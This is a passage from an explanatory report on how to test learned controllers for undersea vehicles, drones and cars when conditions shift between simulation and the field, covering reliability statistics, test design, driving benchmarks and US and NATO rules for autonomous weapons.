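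On the shorter of two routes, the real drone strayed an average of 1.18 metres from the straight line between waypoints, compared with 0.49 metres in simulation. The real drone spent 16% of the time more than 2 metres from the line, which the simulated drone never did. Neither went beyond 5 metres. The simulation would therefore have been a reliable guide for an operator with 5 metres of clearance, but not for one with 2 metres.

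Most position and velocity readings had similar distributions in simulation and flight. The largest mismatch was in yaw, the direction the drone faced. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. Estimates of the wind force also differed, probably because the software measured it relative to the drone's body.

To find where on the route the mismatch occurred, Coursey and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and rebuild simulated readings. When they gave it real readings, its errors were largest on the southward legs, where the real drone faced the opposite way from the simulated one. Removing yaw (the drone's heading) from the data made the errors much smaller.

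The heading accounts for much of the difference in the readings, but not necessarily for the doubled deviation. Coursey and colleagues found that the drone did not stray significantly even when it flew south. The real drone also used a different low-level controller from the simulated one, which could have made it less precise. Flying the route again with a fixed heading would show how much the heading mattered. The study is also a limited test of prediction, because the researchers measured the wind during the flights and entered it into the simulator afterwards. Before a mission, they would also have had to forecast the wind.

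### Docking an AUV

In *From Simulation to Reality*, Bharti, Tunçay and colleagues (2025) at Heriot-Watt University tested a simulation-trained policy on an underwater docking task. They had first given the learning algorithm examples from a PID controller, so that it did not have to discover docking from random movements. The vehicle found its position from printed visual markers. The abstract states that "real experiments validate our approach" but gives no success rates.

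The trial is useful evidence because docking requires more precise control than holding position in open water, and because the *Learning to Dock* study of payloads took place only in simulation. The trial supports the claim that a docking policy can transfer from simulation to a vehicle, but it tested only one policy, so it cannot show whether policies that perform better in simulation also perform better on the vehicle. The camera might also lose sight of the visual markers in murky water, however well the policy steers.

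### A decisive study

A convincing test of whether simulated scores predict performance on the vehicle would start with about twenty policies, trained with different simulators, amounts of randomisation and random seeds. Some should have mediocre simulated scores, because testing only the best policies cannot show whether simulation identifies bad ones. With twenty policies, a rank correlation of 0.6 between simulated and vehicle scores would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

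Before the vehicle enters the water, the team would publish each policy's predicted chance of success at each site. It could then score each prediction as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the vehicle succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The team should compare these scores with those of a simple baseline, such as assuming that every policy will do as well as the last one tested.

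The sites should differ in ways that matter to an AUV. They could be a tank, a lake and a harbour with a current. The team would run the policies in random order at each site so that the weather does not favour one of them. Ten runs for each policy at three sites would make 600 runs, about three times as many as Batista and colleagues completed on the water. That would be expensive but feasible for a small vehicle, though ten runs would still leave each policy's success rate uncertain.

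Teams rarely test bad policies on the vehicle, perhaps because these could damage it. Virtual hazards would reduce the risk. An AUV in open water could receive simulated sonar readings of an imaginary harbour wall, much as the fixed-wing aircraft received images of an imaginary target. This would test the AUV's steering but not its ability to detect a real wall.

The team would have to keep the simulator and policies fixed until it had finished testing at a site. If engineers then used the results to correct the simulator, they would need to publish new forecasts and test them at the next site, because a good match with the old results would show only that the correction fit the data it was based on.

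Finally, the team would publish the results for every policy, including those it stopped early. Readers can't tell from a report on only one successful policy out of 120 whether nearly all of the simulator's best policies work on the vehicle or nearly all fail.

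## What can tests establish about conditions they did not include?

Trials support conclusions about the conditions they sample, and simple arithmetic shows how strong those conclusions are. Applying them to other conditions requires a further reason, such as a physical law that links the new conditions to the old ones. Without such a reason, a navy with results from 600 runs in a tank, a lake and a harbour would still be unsure how the controller would perform at a fourth site.

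### How much a run of successes supports

Let R be the probability that a vehicle completes a mission in the test conditions. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers usually quote the value of R that makes this chance 5%, because a less reliable vehicle would be even less likely to produce such a clean record:

R = 0.05^(1/n)

They can then claim a reliability above R with 95% confidence.

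| Trials, all successful | Reliability supported |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Five successful missions in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a vehicle that fails 45% of its missions still has a 5% chance of completing five in a row. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 missions if none fail, or 473 if one does. An undersea vehicle that makes three dives a day would need about 100 days to complete 299. If the team retrains the model partway through, the count, strictly speaking, starts again.

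The 99% applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose that a tenth of real missions take place in strong currents, which the tests left out. The vehicle might fail all of those missions, so the tests guarantee only

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.891

or about 89% overall. No number of extra trials in calm water can raise that guarantee above 90%. Adding 59 successful trials in strong currents would raise it to 98.6%, although the confidence could fall to 90%, because either of the two estimates might be wrong.

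Testers could instead draw missions at random from real use. Then 299 successes with no failures would support an overall success rate of 99%, and nobody would have to list the conditions. But a new vehicle has no real use to draw from, and the success rate is an average over one mix of missions. If the navy moves the vehicle to a strait where half the missions meet strong currents, the old rate no longer applies.

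### Waypoints and independent trials

The arithmetic requires independent trials, but waypoints within one run are not independent because they share the same ballast, battery, sensor calibration and current. If the ballast is wrong, the vehicle may miss every waypoint.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when the results within a run are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. If each run has m waypoints, then N waypoints are worth roughly

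N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The payload test in *CORL-AUV* had 15 waypoints in five runs. These are worth 15 trials if ρ is 0, 7.5 if it is 0.5, and 5 if it is 1, so the reliability they support drops from 82% to 67% or 55%. A team with a limited budget learns more from trials on different days, at different sites and with separately trained policies than from longer runs.

### Choosing the test conditions

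The simplest test for shift varies one factor at a time. Suppose a team cares about water clarity, current, payload and seabed, and chooses three settings for each. It can start with clear, still water over sand and no payload, then change each factor in turn, covering nine conditions in total. If the vehicle fails only with a heavy payload, the cause is obvious.

Tests that change only one factor at a time don't show how a controller copes when two factors change together. A vehicle inspecting a harbour wall might cope with murky water or a current alone but fail when it meets both, because the current pushes it too far away to see the wall through the murky water.

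Testing every combination would take 81 conditions, or 4,779 trials at 59 trials each. A common compromise is to include every pair of settings at least once, which takes only nine conditions:

| Condition | Water | Current | Payload | Seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | None | None | Sand |
| 2 | Clear | Weak | Light | Mud |
| 3 | Clear | Strong | Heavy | Rock |
| 4 | Hazy | None | Light | Rock |
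| 5 | Hazy | Weak | Heavy | Sand |
| 6 | Hazy | Strong | None | Mud |
| 7 | Murky | None | Heavy | Mud |
| 8 | Murky | Weak | None | Rock |
| 9 | Murky | Strong | Light | Sand |

Four factors with three settings each give 54 possible pairs of settings. Varying one factor at a time covers 30 of these pairs in nine conditions, while a pairwise design can cover all 54 in the same number. But the failures a pairwise design finds are harder to diagnose, and it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

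Another approach is to search for failures in simulation. If a vehicle hits a wall in 0.1% of possible conditions, 300 randomly chosen runs have only a 26% chance of including a collision. A search program can do better by measuring how close the vehicle came to the wall in each run, then trying conditions similar to those in the runs that came closest. A failure found this way shows that the vehicle can fail in the simulator but gives no estimate of how often it will. The search also cannot find failures whose causes the simulator leaves out.

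Developers of recognition software can hold out whole sites or seasons for testing. If they split sonar images at random, neighbouring pictures of the same rocks may end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising that patch of seabed. Holding out whole sites, as the Lake Huron shipwreck dataset does, prevents this. The sample size then depends mainly on the number of sites. Good results on 10,000 images from five new sites support only the claim that the model works at more than 55% of similar sites.

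### Two benchmarks from road driving

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built an early public test for learned steering under shift. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, uses the driving simulator CARLA. Each network learns by imitating the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drives routes with features that the town lacks, such as hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right angles. It drives each route ten times from varied starting states. The table gives the percentage of journeys completed without an accident or traffic violation:

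| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Learning by cheating | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| The same, given exact simulator data | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| Deep imitative model | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Robust imitative planning | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

Robust imitative planning, the team's own method, trains several networks to score plans and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. It did best on the unfamiliar roads, but not in the busy town.

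Two older methods, learning by cheating and the deep imitative model, had both achieved nearly 100% on an earlier CARLA benchmark, which trained them in one town and tested them in another. On roundabouts they scored 8% and 20%. The second town was new to them but evidently did not include the kind of change that would make them fail. Similarly, success in a second sandy bay is weak evidence that sonar software will work in a rocky one.

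CARNOVEL also shows why repeating the same tests is a poor substitute for varying them. Conditional imitation learning scored exactly 20% on the five roundabout routes, with a reported standard error of zero. It probably completed the same route every time and always failed the other four. If so, the 50 journeys provided little more information than five would have.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, creates shifts from existing recordings. It uses about 45,000 traffic scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and tests how well networks predict where road users will go next. The researchers scored every scene for its number of irrelevant road users and, separately, for its danger. For each property, they withheld about 15% of the scenes, all from one extreme. For road layout, they grouped similar maps and withheld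 the most distinctive groups. In the test of irrelevant road users, they also deleted those road users from the withheld scenes, which ideally should not affect the predictions.

They trained four established networks and a simple one that ignored the map and other traffic. The table shows how much worse, on average, the five did on the withheld scenes than on new scenes like those in training. The endpoint error is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predictions. A collision means a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

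| Withheld scenes | Change in endpoint error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most irrelevant road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Most dangerous | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

With a random split, the networks' performance would have appeared to drop very little on new data. The choice of measure also mattered, since the dangerous scenes increased endpoint error the least of the three shifts but increased collisions the most.

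Navarro and colleagues also warn against judging a model by how much its performance falls. On the dangerous scenes, the collision rate rose by 45% for a small network called AutoBot and by 27% for the larger Wayformer. But AutoBot's rate was still 3.2%, less than half of Wayformer's 6.6%. A navy comparing two mine detectors should likewise look at how many mines each one misses at the new site, as well as how much its performance fell from the old site.

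As with murky underwater images, each drop in performance may be partly because the scenes are harder, not just unfamiliar. Each network was trained only once per shift, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

### What an undersea version would need

No public undersea benchmark seems to combine controlled changes in conditions with learned steering, though some components exist. Wille and colleagues sorted underwater images by visibility and colour, the Lake Huron dataset holds out sites for testing, and MarineGym can simulate many vehicles at once.

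Developers could use recorded dives to build a version of ControlledShifts for sonar recognition, or for models that predict a vehicle's motion from its commands. They could sort the dives by current strength, train on the calmest 85% and test on the rest. That would require a record of the current, payload, water clarity and seabed type for every dive. A fleet with 200 recorded dives would have only 30 for the test.

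Recordings cannot test a new steering policy, because they contain only the motion that followed the old policy's commands. A steering benchmark would need a simulator like CARNOVEL's, with currents, payloads and thruster faults that every team could reproduce, followed by a smaller set of trials on a common vehicle. The organisers should keep some sites secret, because developers can train for test conditions they know.

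### Military rules in late 2026

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers functions in weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed AUV that surveys the seabed or looks for mines. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though officials can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for approval decisions but no major new limits.

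Under the Department of Defense directive, an earlier approval does not cover a new version of a system if its algorithms or intended operating environment differ substantially from those already reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a change in how the system operates, including one due to machine learning, also requires new testing to confirm that its safety features still work. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference, so officials would have to decide whether moving an armed undersea vehicle from the Baltic to the Gulf qualified, or whether a weekly update did.

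How commanders use a weapon can also affect which rules apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should extend to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, which could bring more recognition software under the directive.

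These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As of early December, the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing to field systems sooner. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes two proposals that were also before Congress, a detailed Senate bill with uncertain prospects and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

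The Pentagon's testing guidance, DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, is broader than the directive because it covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons. NSPM-11 adds a duty to test AI systems for security and reliability, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods and a dedicated test range, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The call for standard methods suggests that programmes still have considerable freedom in how they test. A standard could make results easier to compare, but if it specified only a pass rate, a programme could meet it by testing in easy conditions.

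NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, require AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and call for testing within them throughout a system's life. The principles do not list the changes that should trigger a retest. By implication, a vehicle whose use case covers only sandy coastal water would need a new use case and new tests before operating among rocks, and an updated model would need testing within the existing use case. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to apply them.

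### The Navy's programmes and fixed requirements

US Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors studied how the Navy develops robotic vehicles, interviewing more than 200 officials and visiting test centres and squadrons between January 2023 and March 2025. The unclassified version of their findings, published in June 2026, said that turnover among senior leaders and changing priorities had slowed progress. Separate organisations for air, surface and undersea vehicles competed for money with traditional ships and aircraft, which left little for technologies they could all share.

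The Navy fixed requirements early for its largest undersea drone, the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (Orca). GAO links this approach to long schedules and to vehicles that could not evolve as needs changed. It recommends the iterative process that leading companies use, in which developers refine requirements as they build, test and get feedback from users. Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs* reports that, because of delays, the Navy may never make Orca a formal acquisition programme.

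The public version does not assess how the Navy tests learned components or attribute Orca's delays to them. Its advice still affects testing. If a programme fixes its requirements years before delivery, its test conditions may be out of date when the vehicle arrives. Iterative development lets engineers add conditions as they discover them, but it also produces more versions to retest. If a new version arrived every month, the Navy could not put each one through 299 dives. It would need a short set of repeat tests and a rule for deciding which changes require more testing.

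The Navy agreed with the recommendations and has begun to reorganise. Navy Times reports that a new office, set up in December 2025, is meant to bring together 47 separate programmes. This could make it easier to share test sites and data across vehicles, if the office gives programmes a reason to publish their failures internally.

### Stated limits and open environments

Engineers who favour staged testing argue that a navy can set limits on the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, test inside those limits, and extend them in steps, so it does not need evidence about every condition in the sea. Flight-test teams have long expanded an aircraft's permitted speeds and altitudes this way. For ships, the last stage is operational testing, which GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes as an evaluation in realistic and relevant conditions.

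Staged tests can provide more information than a count of successes. Suppose an AUV uses half its available thrust to hold position in a current of 0.4 metres per second. Drag rises roughly with the square of the current's speed, so the vehicle should need 78% of its thrust at 0.5 metres per second and 113% at 0.6. The team can predict that the vehicle will lose its position at around 0.57 metres per second, and can set an operating limit below that speed without losing a vehicle. If the vehicle needs 95% at 0.5, something is wrong with the model, and the team can stop the tests at that speed.

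This argument is strongest for changes that follow known physics and that the vehicle can measure. It is much weaker for recognition, because no comparable law predicts a network's detection rate on gravel from its rate on sand. Some limits are also hard to enforce, since an AUV that cannot measure the current may exceed a limit on current speed without detecting it. Run-time monitors can help, but they also need testing.

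Critics of test lists point to the variety of real-world conditions. Filos et al. and Navarro et al. both treat encounters with novel situations as inevitable. If a vehicle might meet 100 rare conditions, testing each one 59 times would take 5,900 trials, and testers would first have to identify all 100. The aircraft that chased virtual targets had trouble with a clock that kept running between attempts, which a list of winds, targets and approach angles would not have included.

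Field data can give a rough estimate of how much a list has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next dive meets a new kind of condition at

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of dives

If a team has logged 200 dives and 12 kinds of condition have each appeared exactly once, about 6% of later dives should meet a kind not yet seen. If the vehicle succeeds on 99% of dives in familiar conditions but fails whenever it meets a new kind, its overall reliability would be about 93%. If the number of kinds seen only once keeps rising as fast as the number of dives, the team's list of conditions is far from complete.

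The estimate depends on how the team sorts its dives. A team that records only "calm" and "rough" will soon stop finding new kinds of dive, however varied the seabed is. The estimate also depends on future dives resembling past ones, so it is least reliable when a navy sends the vehicle somewhere new.

A 6% chance of meeting something new may be acceptable for a survey AUV in open water, because the vehicle can usually surface and the crew can try again. It may not be acceptable under ice or in a minefield, where staged testing is a sound basis for use only if the vehicle can measure its limits and stop safely when it reaches one.
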